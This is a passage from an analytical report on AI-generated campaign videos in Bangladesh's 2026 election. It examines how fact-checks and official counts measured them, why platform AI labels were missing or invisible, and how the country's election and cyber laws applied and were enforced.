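Jamaat, BNP and the Awami League each come first in at least one count, partly because the counts measure different things. If a pro-Jamaat page posts a video of an invented fruit seller accusing BNP of extortion, Bubun and Ayon count it under Jamaat, because they go by who posted it. A study that records targets, like the one in Global Voices, would count it under BNP. BNP can therefore be the most frequent target even if Jamaat's supporters are the most active.

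The Awami League's lead in BanglaFact's sample has more to do with how fact-checkers choose their work, because they need a claim they can test. If a video shows a large Awami League march, a fact-checker can look for the event, trace the footage and publish a verdict. When the only false part of a video is a synthetic rickshaw puller who says he will vote for the scales, there is no event to check.

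Suppose one party's supporters post 200 AI videos of invented voters and another's post 40 of invented rallies. If fact-checkers debunk 2 per cent of the voter videos and half of the rally videos, their archives will hold four videos from the first party and 20 from the second. Anyone sampling the archives would wrongly conclude that the second party used AI five times as much as the first.

The numbers in this example are invented, but false claims about the Awami League do fit the pattern. *From election to Iran war* (Das, 2026) uses data from the same nine fact-checking groups for January to March 2026. Of the false claims involving the Awami League, 97 per cent favoured it, and the largest group, 32 per cent, concerned rallies and gatherings. Of those involving BNP and Jamaat, 77 and 78 per cent respectively were hostile. The Awami League was banned and had no candidates to promote, so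 its supporters had more reason to invent signs of strength such as crowds and foreign backing.

Toma's June 2025 collection is another reason to suspect the sampling. Jamaat's supporters were then posting many videos of invented voters, some with very large audiences, yet only three of BanglaFact's 71 items from the next three months concerned Jamaat. The videos may have become less common over the summer, or fact-checkers may have skipped most of them.

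The rankings also depended on timing. Rumor Scanner (2026), another of the nine fact-checking groups, reported that the Awami League was the party most involved in the false claims it detected in 2025. In Das's data for early 2026, also drawn from fact-checks, BNP appeared in 31 per cent of political misinformation, Jamaat in 21 per cent and the Awami League in 12 per cent. The approaching election shifted attention to the parties that could win it, so BanglaFact's ranking would probably have been different in January even with the same method.

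### The Election Commission's figure of 86,000

The largest number in circulation probably results from a misunderstanding. DigiBangla Tech's *EC Detects 86,000 AI-Driven Misinformation Contents Ahead of February 12 Polls* (2026) cites officials as saying that the Election Commission had identified 86,000 pieces of AI-generated misinformation by 2 February. The commission had used eMonitor+, a social media monitoring system from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP).

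A UNDP factsheet, *United Nations Support to the 13th National Parliamentary Electoral Cycle of Bangladesh* (2026), reports a similar number, more than 93,430, but as the count of all posts that AI and human monitors had processed and analysed with eMonitor+ by 3 February. If the 86,000 were all AI-generated misinformation, they would make up about 92 per cent of that total, which is hard to believe.

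UNDP's *Monitoring Digital Media during Nepal's 2026 Elections* (2026) describes the same system, in which AI software collects and analyses posts and people can then verify a smaller sample. This suggests a simpler explanation, that someone may have mistaken posts analysed *by* AI for posts made *with* AI. Without a published breakdown from the commission, the 86,000 should not be used as a count of AI content.

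### The Canadian election study and the missing denominator

To calculate what share of campaign content was AI-made, researchers need the total number of comparable posts, including those made without AI. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) provides such a total for Canada's federal election of 28 April 2025. The researchers collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April. They ran a detector on every image and flagged 5.9 per cent. The study calls all the flagged images "deepfakes", including AI pictures that show no real person.

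The researchers also measured the detector's errors on 1,220 images from the same social media data. It correctly classified 99.2 per cent of the real images and 77.9 per cent of the AI images. With *p* as the true share of AI images, the flagged share should be

0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) = 0.059,

which gives a *p* of about 6.6 per cent. The detector missed more AI images than it wrongly flagged real ones, so the published figure is slightly too low, as the researchers themselves note. No such correction is possible for the Bangladeshi counts, whose error rates are unknown.

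AI images made up 7.9 per cent of the image posts on X but drew 0.5 per cent of the views, and politically harmful ones drew 0.1 per cent. Nearly half of the AI images were harmless or unrelated to politics. Realistic fabricated pictures were less common but drew more views than most other political categories.

These results don't apply directly to Bangladesh. The Canadian researchers studied still images and did not cover Facebook or TikTok, and Canada's election took place a month before Google released Veo 3. The typical Bangladeshi item was a realistic video with speech, most like the fabricated pictures that did comparatively well in Canada. Some of these videos appeared on pages with large followings, whereas most of the accounts that shared many AI images in Canada were small.

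Two projects in Bangladesh collected enough posts for a similar calculation. The EU observers' 173 videos are about 0.03 per cent of their 500,000 posts, but this is a fair estimate only if they checked every post for AI, which they do not say they did. The peacebuilding organisation Build Up classified about 499,000 posts from Facebook, TikTok and X between August 2025 and February 2026. Its *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) reports 35,600 cases of misinformation or disinformation, about 7 per cent, but its key findings do not separate AI-made posts from the rest.

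The Bangladeshi counts agree on several points. Most AI items in the samples from Raso, BanglaFact and The Daily Star were videos. AI accounted for a minority of the falsehoods that fact-checkers debunked, 12 per cent in Raso's dataset and 16 per cent in FactWatch's. The EU observers and The Daily Star both found more AI items supporting Jamaat than BNP. Monitors also recorded more AI items as the vote approached, with The Daily Star's weekly count rising from 9 to 33 over its month of monitoring. The counts share sources, which weakens this agreement. The Daily Star built its watchlist partly from other fact-checkers' information, and several of the other counts reuse the same fact-checks.

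None of the counts measures the AI share of all campaign content, because each team began with accounts or claims that had already attracted attention, or did not check every post for AI. A random sample would have come much closer. If researchers had drawn 5,000 of the EU observers' posts at random and found that 2 per cent were AI-made, the margin of sampling error would have been about 0.4 percentage points. The estimate would still have covered only the monitored accounts, and mistakes in recognising AI would have made it less certain.

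## Why platform labels were missing or invisible

In January 2026, Meta, YouTube and TikTok all required people to disclose realistic AI video, including videos of invented voters speaking in a market. But the platforms relied largely on uploaders to declare AI use, and many did not. Even when uploaders declared it on Facebook, people using its website or Facebook Lite saw no label.

### How a label reaches the viewer

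Before a platform can label a video as AI-made, it has to learn that AI made it. The simplest way is for the uploader to tick a box saying so when posting. Otherwise, the platform can look for a provenance signal, which is information about the video's origin stored in the file or hidden in its picture or sound. It can also run a detector on the video itself.

The platform then decides whether its labelling rule applies, since cartoons and minor edits are usually exempt. Finally, the app has to display the label where the viewer will see it.

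Labelling can fail at every step. Uploaders can leave the AI disclosure box unticked, editing can remove the signal, and detectors miss many AI videos. Staff may review a video too late or not at all, and an app may leave out the notice or hide it in a menu. The viewer sees the same unlabelled video in each case, so Dismislab's count alone cannot show which step failed.

### What the platforms required in January 2026

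Facebook's rule comes from Meta's *Misinformation* policy, whose change log lists no revision after 7 April 2025. YouTube's comes from the help page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, which the company has since rewritten. TikTok's is a short clause in its community guidelines, which ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, copied in July 2026.

| | Facebook | YouTube | TikTok |
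|---|---|---|---|
| What the uploader must disclose | Photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that is digitally created or altered | Realistic content that puts words or actions on a real person, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a scene that never happened | Realistic people or scenes made or edited with AI |
| What applies to elections | A possible extra label for content with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter | A more prominent label, in the video player | A ban on AI content that misleads about matters of public importance |
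| Penalty for not disclosing | Unspecified penalties that Meta "may" apply | A label the uploader cannot remove; for persistent offenders, possible removal of videos or suspension from the programme that pays creators | None stated in the clause |

The typical video in Dismislab's sample clearly needed a label. On a help page, Meta's example of a video that needs one is a realistic scene of people walking around an outdoor market, which is similar to the video of the old man who promised his vote to BNP. Still images were exempt, so nobody had to label a forged photocard, even one made with AI.

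Meta removes misinformation about whether a candidate is running, so the Facebook deepfake of Samiran Dewan withdrawing from the race called for removal, not just a label.

Meta separately requires advertisers to disclose AI-made or AI-edited pictures, video and sound in political advertisements. That rule does not cover unpaid posts on supporters' pages.

YouTube's pages differ on how firm its election rule was. The help page says only that a more prominent label "may" appear on sensitive topics. The elections page says the label appears in both the player and the description, whatever the language, so videos in Bangla were not exempt. YouTube also promised that disclosure would not reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money.

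TikTok had recently loosened its wording on endorsements. Its April 2024 guidelines banned AI content that falsely showed public figures making an endorsement (TikTok, 2024). According to BusinessGhana's *TikTok's new guidelines add subtle changes*, a later revision replaced this with a general ban on misleading content. A deepfake like the one of Zubaida Rahman asking for votes would plainly have broken the older rule, but under the newer one moderators must first judge whether it misleads the public. The change matters less for videos of invented voters, who are not public figures.

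The 2024 guidelines also let uploaders use their own caption, watermark or sticker instead of TikTok's label. If TikTok still accepted these in January 2026, a video without TikTok's label could have complied with the rule.

### Labelled and unlabelled videos on the same Facebook page

Some Facebook pages in Dismislab's sample had both labelled and unlabelled AI videos, most likely because the people running the pages disclosed the use of AI in some videos but not others.

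Meta had no automatic way to label most AI video. According to *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's handling of content, the company could detect AI metadata and add an "AI info" label automatically only for still images. A video got the label if its uploader disclosed using AI or, infrequently, if the case reached Meta's policy team. Meta may also label videos made with its own AI tools, but many of the Bangladeshi videos probably came from Google's Veo.

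The labels on roughly 230 Facebook videos in Dismislab's sample therefore probably reflect disclosure by uploaders more than action by Meta. If so, uploaders disclosed AI use in about two in five videos even though they were unlikely to be caught if they didn't. The other three in five had no label, which shows how rarely Meta stepped in when an uploader did not disclose.

Several people may have run the same page, and some of them may not have known or cared about the rule. Others may have deliberately left the box unticked because a label would have undermined the endorsement. The Board made a similar point about a page that posed as a news source, whose owner was unlikely to make a disclosure that would expose the deception.

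The threat of a penalty was also weak. Meta told the Board that it penalised users only after they repeatedly failed to disclose, and only in cases that had reached its specialist staff. It could then limit the distribution of their posts or suspend some account features for a time. Meta did not publish these details in its policy, so a page administrator in Bangladesh could not have known the penalty.

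In the Board's case, the uploader did not disclose its use of AI. On 15 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings and presented it as live footage from Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views.

Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not send it for human review. A separate program did flag it as possible misinformation and queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta's policy team reviewed the video only after the Board chose the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

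The Oversight Board ruled that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label, which Meta reserves for AI content likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's policy team could apply this label, after human review. The Board had earlier found that Meta should have put a "High-Risk" label on a digitally altered political video in the Philippines. Neither case comes from Bangladesh, but Meta's procedures were general, so an AI video from a page such as Uttorbongo Television would also have had to be escalated to the policy team to get a high-risk label.

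### The same clip on two platforms

Abrar and Islam describe one AI video that had no label on either a Facebook page or the linked TikTok account. A deepfake of Zubaida Rahman also had no label on Facebook or YouTube.

Each platform separately asks uploaders to disclose AI video, and someone who doesn't disclose it on one platform probably won't on another. Reliable detection would have caught some of these copies, so the missing labels on both platforms suggest that neither company made up for the lack of disclosure.

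The Zubaida Rahman video is the clearer labelling failure. YouTube required disclosure whenever AI made a real person appear to say something they had not said, and it promised on its election page to show a label in the player. It could also have added a label without the uploader's consent.

### Why a watermark need not produce a label

Google puts its SynthID watermark in Veo videos, but the watermark leads to a label on Facebook only if Facebook can read it and chooses to act on it.

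The two main forms of provenance signal both have weaknesses. One is metadata, a record attached to the file. The industry's main metadata standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Meta. Any company can build software to read C2PA metadata, but the record is easy to remove, deliberately or by accident. A screen recording creates a new file without it, and an editing program may drop it on export. Anyone who joined several eight-second clips into one street interview had to use an editor, so the metadata may have been lost before the video reached Facebook.

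The other form is an invisible watermark such as SynthID, which is harder to lose. Dismislab found Google's watermark in videos from Uttorbongo Television, so it had survived in at least some campaign material. But other platforms can use it only if they have access to Google's detector and scan their uploads with it. In its account of Meta's automatic labelling, the Board mentions only metadata on still images.

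Companies may also not read each other's metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had recorded the images' origin in a metadata field that IPTC maintains, and IPTC concluded that the other platforms did not check that field. OpenAI and Google's Gemini use C2PA metadata instead.

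Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped drive the C2PA standard, told the publication Indicator that many platforms read the signal but sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users.

Google owns both YouTube and Veo, so the barrier between companies cannot explain the missing labels on YouTube. According to its help page, YouTube would automatically disclose AI use in posts and Shorts, its short vertical videos, made with its own AI tools. People who used other tools had to disclose AI use themselves during upload. A supporter who made a clip in a separate Google app could therefore upload it without a label, even if Google's watermark was still in the file.

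### What audits of AI labels found

An Indicator audit published in October 2025 used files known to be AI-made, which avoids the uncertainty over how Dismislab identified its videos. Over three weeks, Indicator posted AI images and videos in 516 posts across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos.

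TikTok's result is striking because the company had announced support for Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA's system, more than a year earlier. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok said at the time it was the first video-sharing platform to implement them. The audit is consistent with Dismislab's result for TikTok, although Dismislab's result came from only two accounts.

Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of their test posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or 14 per cent. Whether a file was labelled depended on the platform, the tool that made it and the upload device. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

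YouTube labelled about half of Indicator's test files, far above the 5.5 per cent in Dismislab's sample. YouTube had improved in the meantime, but the difference in files may explain more of the gap. Indicator posted files it had just made with known tools, whereas people often edit or copy campaign clips before posting them, which can destroy the metadata. The audit may therefore overstate how well YouTube labelled political videos in ordinary use.

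Neither audit included Facebook, so Instagram is the best available guide to how Meta labels AI content. The comparison is loose, because the March figure for Instagram covers images, for which Meta had automatic detection. The Board's account suggests that Facebook was even less able to label AI videos without the uploader's help.

### Labels that some users could not see

Facebook did not display the labels on the roughly 230 labelled videos to people watching on the web or in Facebook Lite. The uploaders had disclosed the use of AI and Meta had accepted the disclosures, so neither dishonesty nor poor detection can explain why those viewers saw no label.

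When Meta changed the name of its AI label to "AI info" in July 2024, it said it was starting to introduce the label everywhere, though a spokesperson told The Verge that it might appear in the mobile apps before the web. About 18 months later, Dismislab still could not find the label on the web version.

Meta has not publicly explained why the label was missing from Lite. Perhaps its engineers build features for the smaller app separately and had not added this one. The omission probably affected poorer and rural users most.

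The effect on viewers can be large. If 40 per cent of videos have a label, all videos get the same number of views, and half of those views come through the main app, only 20 per cent of views would include a label.

YouTube's label was also easy to miss. For most videos it appeared in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. According to the old help page, labels would show only on phones and tablets "for now". YouTube had promised them "soon" for desktop computers and televisions in an earlier announcement, *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*.

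If the help page was still accurate in January 2026, people watching on a computer would not have seen even the ten YouTube labels in Dismislab's sample, and all 807 videos across both sites would have appeared unlabelled to them. This does not cast doubt on the count of 171 unlabelled YouTube videos, because the researchers found ten labels and must have used a device that displayed them.

TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, had a similar problem. An earlier investigation by Mozilla and AI Forensics, which Abrar and Islam quote, found that it lacked labels for AI-generated content, graphic videos, misinformation and dangerous stunts. It also cut video descriptions short, which could remove a creator's own disclosure. Abrar and Islam do not say whether TikTok later fixed this. None of the 50 TikTok videos in their sample had labels, so the problem made no difference to them.

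### Election support from the platforms

The companies gave Bangladesh little attention during the campaign. The EU Election Observation Mission reports that only TikTok had a formal agreement with the Election Commission. TikTok also offered country-specific support, including an Election Information Centre in its app. Google offered none and had no partnership with Bangladeshi fact-checkers.

The observers considered Meta's approach the most important gap. By their figures, Meta had more than 73 million users in Bangladesh, but it entered the campaign without a dedicated election centre and worked with only three fact-checking organisations. They also found that automated moderation struggled with political posts that mixed Bangla and English slang, a problem local staff could have helped with.

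TikTok had an election centre, yet none of the TikTok videos in Dismislab's sample had a label, so a centre alone would not have got the videos labelled. But Meta's high-risk labels depended on someone bringing a video to its policy team. Staff assigned to the election could have done this for the most-watched clips and, after finding one undisclosed AI video, checked the page's other posts.

Abrar and Islam quote no reply from Meta, Google or TikTok, and no later public response to their findings is known. Indicator reported that Meta and TikTok declined to comment on the record about the October 2025 audit, but did not dispute its results and described labelling as a work in progress. Google did not respond.

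### Changes since the election

In May 2026, YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content from the expanded description to directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). It also began to label videos automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the uploader has not disclosed.

Uploaders can still undo many of these automatic labels. According to YouTube's current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, they can answer "No" to the question about AI use if they think the system made a mistake. They cannot do so when YouTube's own tools made the video, when it contains C2PA metadata, or when staff applied the label after a review. A campaigner whose editing program had stripped the metadata could therefore often remove a correct label by falsely answering "No".

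In its March decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a separate policy on AI content, a public explanation of penalties and much more frequent high-risk labels. Meta replied on 8 May. It declined to write a separate policy and said it was still assessing the other two requests, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (Mansour, 2026). Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

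On 2 December 2026, Meta announced a clearer penalty for undisclosed AI content on Facebook and Instagram. When Meta detects such content, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the disclosure or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly fail to disclose will no longer be recommended to new people (Harrison Dupré, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The rule took effect immediately and now also covers realistic still images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

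Meta is also changing the label for some accounts from "AI creator" to "AI-generated Page", to make it clearer when a page features an AI-generated person. The new label could suit a page built around one invented character better than a page that shows a different voter in every video.

The new penalty addresses the weak incentive to disclose, but it works only on videos that Meta detects, and detection was the main weakness in January. For users of Facebook Lite, the penalty has one advantage over a label, because Meta can recommend a post to fewer people even on a version of the app that does not display "AI info".

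## What Bangladeshi law required and how it was enforced

Bangladeshi law allowed parties to campaign with AI but not to deceive voters with it. This distinction explains why two accounts of the election appear to disagree. Abrar and Islam write that the use of AI in political campaigns was not prohibited, referring to AI as a campaign tool. The EU Election Observation Mission is describing the use of AI to imitate popular support when it introduces the 173 AI videos it found with the words "although prohibited by law".

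Both statements need qualifying. Abrar and Islam go on to quote the rules that deceptive videos may have broken, under the heading "Violation of Bangladesh laws". The observers' phrase is too broad if it means that all 173 videos were illegal, because whether a video broke the rules depends on what it claimed and why someone made it.

### The code of conduct and Article 73A

The Election Commission issued its code of conduct for parties and candidates on 10 November 2025. Rule 16(b) bans the use of AI "with dishonest intent" in any election matter, including campaigning. Rule 16(g) is more detailed, and a breach has to meet three conditions:

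- A party, a candidate or someone acting on a candidate's behalf creates, publishes, promotes or shares the content.
- The content is false, misleading, biased, hateful, obscene, indecent or defamatory, whether or not AI made it.
- The purpose is to mislead voters, attack someone's character or damage a reputation.

The interim government also added Article 73A to the Representation of the People Order, the main election statute. According to the EU observers' summary, the article bans false or misleading content, including AI-generated material, that is intended to harm candidates, influence the result or impair the integrity of the election. It also bans using bots and fake accounts to spread disinformation.

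Breaking the code can lead to six months in prison, a fine or both. A breach of Article 73A is a "corrupt practice", and the High Court can void an election if the winner, or anyone acting with the winner's knowledge or connivance, committed one. The challenger does not have to prove that the corrupt practice changed the result. But only candidates who stood in the constituency, not voters, can bring such a case.

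Press reports sometimes confuse the two texts. Prothom Alo attributes the wording of rule 16(g), including its limit to parties, candidates and people acting for them, to the Representation of the People Order. The observers mention no such limit in Article 73A. A supporter with no link to a party who made videos might therefore fall outside rule 16(g) but still break Article 73A.

As reported, none of these provisions requires an AI label. The roughly 567 videos without one in the main apps may have broken the platforms' rules. But a missing label alone did not break Bangladeshi law, so Dismislab's 70 per cent is not the share of videos that were illegal.

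Compulsory labels were already under discussion before the Commission issued the code. In Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections*, published in 2025, the fact-checker Qadaruddin Shishir proposed allowing positive AI campaign videos with a disclaimer and banning negative ones. Fahmidul Huq, who teaches at Bard College in the United States, also called for labels. The Commission instead adopted a test of intent, which is much harder to apply than checking for a label.

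### An invented voter, a shopkeeper and a false withdrawal

Md. Ruhul Amin Mollick, the Election Commission's director of public relations, told Abrar and Islam that "dishonest intent" primarily means spreading false information. He said criticism was acceptable if it contained no false or fabricated claims. This reading makes the rule easier to apply because claims are easier to check than motives, but it works better for some videos than for others.

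The law is hardest to apply to an invented voter who praises a party. The old man in the market accuses nobody, and the clip's only clear falsehood is that he exists and has decided to vote for BNP. A prosecutor could argue that this is enough to mislead voters about the party's support. The maker could reply that the clip was a dramatisation, like an advertisement with an actor.

The law did not require an AI label, but a visible one would help the maker's defence, because telling viewers that a voter is artificial suggests the maker did not intend to pass him off as real.

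The video of an invented shopkeeper accusing BNP members of extortion is a clearer breach. The incident he describes did not happen, even if real shopkeepers have suffered extortion. He names nobody, so it would be difficult to show that the video damaged a particular person's reputation. But rule 16(g) also covers content meant to mislead voters, and Mollick's reading clearly rules out fabricated accusations.

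A deepfake in which a candidate appears to withdraw is the easiest case. The claim is false, its maker almost certainly knows this, and a voter who believes it may switch to another candidate the same day. The main difficulty is finding out who made it. A rival who benefited would risk losing the seat only if he had been involved or had knowingly gone along with it.

The same problem affects the other two cases. If most makers were independent supporters, as those who have discussed their work say, rule 16(g) may not have applied to them.

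Jyotirmoy Barua, a Supreme Court lawyer, told Abrar and Islam that the law was not clear enough. He thought AI content should have to carry a disclaimer and that the Commission should have issued explicit instructions. His criticism applies most strongly to the invented voter. DigiBanglaTech's *Artificial Intelligence and Accountability* (2025) translates the wording in rule 16(b) as "malicious intent", while Dismislab translates it as "dishonest intent". Someone who invents a contented voter is being dishonest but may not be malicious.

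The word "biased" in rule 16(g) is also too broad, because almost all campaign material is biased. Only the condition about intent stops the rule from covering ordinary political advertising.

Barua said on 31 January that the Commission could still make labels compulsory for the rest of the campaign. The EU observers mention no such order in their account of the rules.

### Asking for votes before 22 January

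According to Prothom Alo, nobody was allowed to ask for votes for an electoral symbol before the official campaign began on 22 January, a week after Dismislab's count ended. The Commission allocated the symbols to candidates on 21 January. The old man in the market had already promised his vote to the sheaf of paddy on 4 January.

If the ban covered online posts, it would have been much easier to enforce than the rules on AI. An official would have had to show only the video's date and its request for votes, not that AI had made it or that its maker meant to deceive anyone. Some videos would still have fallen outside the ban, such as the one in which an AI-generated girl says Tarique Rahman's name gives her hope, because praise is not necessarily a request for votes.

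It is unclear whether the ban covered online posts. Abdul Alim, a former member of the Election System Reform Commission, told Prothom Alo that the law did not clearly state whether parties could campaign online before the Election Commission allocated symbols. He thought the Election Commission could act in such cases but saw no sign that it was doing so.

The EU observers took a stricter view and counted online mobilisation as early campaigning. In some cases, officials responded with warnings, demands for an explanation and minor fines. The observers do not say whether any of these cases concerned online posts.

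### Warnings and complaints

The Election Commission expected AI to cause problems in the election. UNB's *EC devises strategy to curb AI, social media misuse ahead of elections* reported before the vote that the Commission regarded online misinformation as a major challenge. In a televised address on 12 December 2025, Chief Election Commissioner A. M. M. Nasir Uddin said AI-made misinformation was increasing daily and promised action under the law. On 23 December, officials discussed the subject again with returning officers, who run the vote in each constituency. The Commission publicly repeated its concern on 20 January.

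By 19 January, however, Prothom Alo had found no report of action against anyone. The office of the head of the interim government referred the newspaper's questions to the information technology ministry. Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who was in charge of the ministry, said it had set up a hotline and four email addresses for complaints and was processing the reports it received. He gave no figures for complaints or removals.

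The army's warning of 14 January had little visible effect. Four days later, the video of a man in army uniform supporting a party was still online.

On 22 January, the day the campaign began, DigiBanglaTech's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot* (2026) also reported no strict enforcement. Tanvir Hasan Joha, a cybersecurity analyst, said Bangladesh needed legal agreements with Facebook and YouTube so that the companies would identify people who spread disinformation. Without that information, the authorities could hardly prosecute an anonymous page administrator.

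The government could also ask platforms to remove content under the Cyber Security Ordinance of 2025. The ordinance required a tribunal's approval within three days of a removal, and the content had to go back up if the tribunal refused. The ordinance also required the government to publish information on what it had blocked or removed.

According to the EU observers, the authorities did not apply these safeguards and published nothing about removal requests during the campaign. The ordinance also gave whoever posted the content no right to be notified or to appeal. Some AI videos may therefore have been removed at the government's request without any public record.

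### The adjudication committees

The main enforcement bodies were 300 Electoral Enquiry and Adjudication Committees, each made up of one judge covering one constituency. The Commission set them up on 14 December, so they were working throughout the period of Dismislab's count. They could act on a complaint or on their own initiative, summon people, demand evidence and hold summary trials, which follow a quick, simplified procedure.

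A committee could also report to the Commission within three days of finishing an inquiry and propose that the Commission order someone to stop an act or correct false information. This process might have worked for a video posted in early January, but it was too slow for a false claim on polling day that a candidate had withdrawn.

The EU observers give two sets of figures for the committees' work. They do not explain the differences.

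| | Observers' account of the campaign | Official Commission data |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 510 adjudicated | 595 investigated |
| Summary trials | More than 50 | 228 |
| People fined | At least 55 | 294 |
| People sentenced to prison | Not given | 5 |
| Cases referred to the police | 15 | 11 |

The official figures may include later cases, but that cannot explain why they show fewer referrals to the police. By those figures, each committee investigated about two cases on average.

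Most cases concerned breaches of the code of conduct, including early canvassing. Neither set of figures shows how many cases involved AI. The observers mention no penalty for an AI video, nor do Abrar and Islam or the press reports from January, but a fine in a local case could easily have gone unreported.

The authorities did punish other offences. The Commission deployed another 656 judicial magistrates between 10 and 14 February, and they held 108 summary trials and sent 60 people to prison. A general reluctance to punish is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of known AI cases.

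A better explanation is that the committees, as the observers found, lacked the technical means and capacity to enforce the rules on online content. Some depended on the police or returning officers for transport. Their local structure was also poorly suited to online content, because an anonymous Facebook page with a national audience did not clearly fall within any one judge's constituency.

Candidates had to register their social media accounts with the Commission and report what they spent on online campaigning. This helped officials monitor the candidates' accounts, but many of the AI videos came from supporters' pages. Neither the code nor Article 73A required platforms to identify the people behind those pages.

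### Labelling rules in India and the European Union

India's Election Commission gave parties more precise instructions before the 2025 state election in Bihar. According to Abrar and Islam, it required them to label AI-made or altered material in political advertisements with words such as "AI-Generated", covering at least 10 per cent of the picture. An official can check whether a video complies without knowing why someone made it.

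In May 2024, the Election Commission of India told parties to remove fake content within three hours of learning about it (*ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms*, 2024). If Bangladesh had adopted a similar rule, a party could not have defended an unlabelled AI video of an invented voter as a harmless dramatisation.

But these Indian instructions applied to political parties. None of the 21 pages in Dismislab's sample had a proven link to a party, so a similar rule in Bangladesh might not have applied to most of the videos unless it also covered unofficial supporters or the platforms.

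Abrar and Islam also cite the European Union's AI Act, which they say, not quite accurately, requires a disclaimer on artificial images, sound or video in any political campaign. Article 50 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it was made with AI, whether or not the content is political.

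The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that falsely appears authentic and resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". A video of a real candidate withdrawing clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a video of an invented man in an unnamed market does. The duty to disclose does not apply to personal, non-professional use, which might exempt an unpaid supporter but probably not someone who runs pages for income.

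Under the Act as adopted, Article 50 would apply from 2 August 2026, almost six months after Bangladesh voted. At the time of the vote, its label requirement was therefore a model for future rules and had not yet been applied in an election.

Canada has since chosen a narrower approach. BetaKit's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* describes a law against imitations that people are likely to mistake for a real political figure, with exemptions for parody and satire. Such a law would cover a fake video of a candidate withdrawing, but not a video of an invented voter or shopkeeper.

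### Platform duties and new removal powers

The EU observers recommended that Bangladesh place binding duties on social media companies. These could include agreed procedures for working with the authorities, special measures around elections, openness about recommendation algorithms and regular reports on moderation. The observers saw limited value in relying mainly on removal orders for cooperation, because the authorities issue them only after harmful content has appeared.

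The new BNP government nevertheless concentrated on removing content. In April 2026 parliament replaced the cyber ordinance with an Act, known in English as both the Cyber Security Act and the Cyber Protection Act. It amended the Act on 30 June to speed up the removal of harmful and defamatory AI content, according to BSS's *Cyber Security Amendment Bill, 2026 passed in JS* (2026).

The information technology minister, Fakir Mahbub Anam, said the amendment would require companies such as Meta to remove disputed content within a set time. It also allowed the telecommunications regulator and other agencies to block content and request users' data.

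Access to users' data could help investigators find out who runs an anonymous page, which was a major obstacle in January, but it could also expose a government critic. Jamaat and independent members asked for a review and public consultation before the final vote, but the house rejected their requests and passed the bill unanimously. The BSS report doesn't mention compulsory AI labels or the transparency reports that the EU observers had recommended.

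On 8 July, Information Minister Zahir Uddin Swapon told parliament that the government had launched two projects against the misuse of AI and deepfakes. He said the existing staff could not handle the problem alone and that Bangladesh would also draw on China's experience with AI, according to BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026). The BSS report does not give the projects' names, budgets or methods, so it is unclear whether they would provide the technical help that election officials lacked.

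The Election Commission was also revising its own rules. Observer's *EC prohibits microphones, AI-generated campaign in UP polls* (2026) reported on 23 July that the Commission had drafted a code for elections to union parishads, the lowest tier of rural local government. The article describes tighter rules on AI content and higher penalties, although its headline suggests a complete ban on AI-generated campaigning.

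### Longer prison terms and the case against them

In late July, Prothom Alo's *10 years’ imprisonment for spreading rumours, disinformation* described a further draft amendment to the cyber law. Policymakers told the newspaper that fake AI videos, recordings and images were the reason for the tougher penalties. The draft would cover far more people than the election code and punish offenders far more severely.

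| Provision | Conduct | Who it covers | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 election code | Deceptive or defamatory campaign content | Parties, candidates and people acting for them | 6 months |
| Draft Section 25 | Defamatory or derogatory content, including AI content | Anyone | 5 years, or 10 if the target is a woman or a minor |
| Draft Section 26A | Rumours and disinformation | Anyone | 10 years |

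The fine under Section 26A could reach 4 million taka, about 32,000 US dollars. The draft defines disinformation as false or misleading information deliberately published to deceive or harm others. This definition could cover a video of an invented voter, and its maker would then face up to 20 times the maximum prison term under the election code.

The definition of a rumour is more troubling because it covers any unverified claim that creates, or risks creating, confusion, panic, unrest or social instability, even if the claim is true and the person who publishes it intends no harm. A journalist could therefore break this law by correctly reporting a candidate's withdrawal before anyone had confirmed it.

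Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*, a joint statement by four human rights organisations on 22 September, accepts that the government has a duty to fight cybercrime but objects that words in the draft such as "rumour" and "humiliation" are vague. It also objects that the draft would allow detention before trial, so the police could lock someone up before a court had decided whether a disputed post was false.

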